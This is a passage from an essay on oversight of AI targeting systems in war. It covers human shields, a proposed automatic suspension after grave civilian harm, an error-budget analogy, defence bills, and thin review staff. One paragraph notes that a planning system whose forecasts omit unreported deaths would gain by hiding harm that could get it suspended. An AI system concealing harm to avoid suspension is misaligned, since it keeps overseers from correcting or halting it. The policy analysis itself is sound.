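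The planner would do better to look for another way to stop the launcher, such as intercepting its rockets or waiting until it moves. This reduces what the enemy gains from human shields without killing the people used as shields. Where no such option exists, a penalty gives the enemy some protection, and people near other launchers may be harmed as a result. But an enemy can exploit a light penalty too. If it wants outrage, recruits or a split between allies, it can fire from beside a school and wait for the planner to bomb the site.

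### A pause after grave harm

An automatic pause would respond to a single disaster even if that disaster barely changed the long-run average. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Brian Hudson proposes that Congress require such a pause after credible evidence of grave civilian harm. The military would temporarily stop using the system in comparable missions, independent reviewers would examine its data and the approval process, and the public would get an explanation of the system's role.

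Hudson borrows the idea from the "error budget" in software engineering, under which a team stops releasing new features once its service has failed too often. He adds that the Red Cross has recommended retesting or suspending military AI systems when doubts arise about their reliability or legality. His rule would not treat every civilian death as a crime or ban AI from war.

After Minab, such a pause could have given reviewers time to look for other schools listed as military sites. But officers would have had to plan similar strikes without the software, perhaps with the same old database and less help in checking it. If the software prevents more mistakes than it causes, suspending it could kill people. A narrow pause would reduce that risk. It could, for instance, cover only strikes on buildings whose database entries nobody has recently checked, and leave tools for verifying targets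 running.

A commander who fears a pause has a reason not to look for bodies, so the trigger should not depend only on the military's own findings. An enemy could also fake evidence to trigger a pause, so reviewers should be able to lift it quickly if the evidence is discredited. As with public support, the planner's forecasts should assume that every death becomes known. Otherwise, the planner would gain by hiding harm that would get it suspended.

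Bills in Congress cover parts of this. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, though Hudson notes that the bill would not require an automatic pause. The Senate committee's text would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A record of near misses could reveal a bad database entry before anyone dies. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) conclude in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that important gaps in civilian protection remain.

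It is also unclear who would carry out the reviews. Allam reports that the Trump administration has fired inspectors general, whose job was to investigate their own departments, and Zhang reports that Central Command has one person left working on civilian harm. Commanders would soon press to abolish the rule if a pause lasted until that person finished an investigation, but they could wait out a pause that ended automatically after 30 days.
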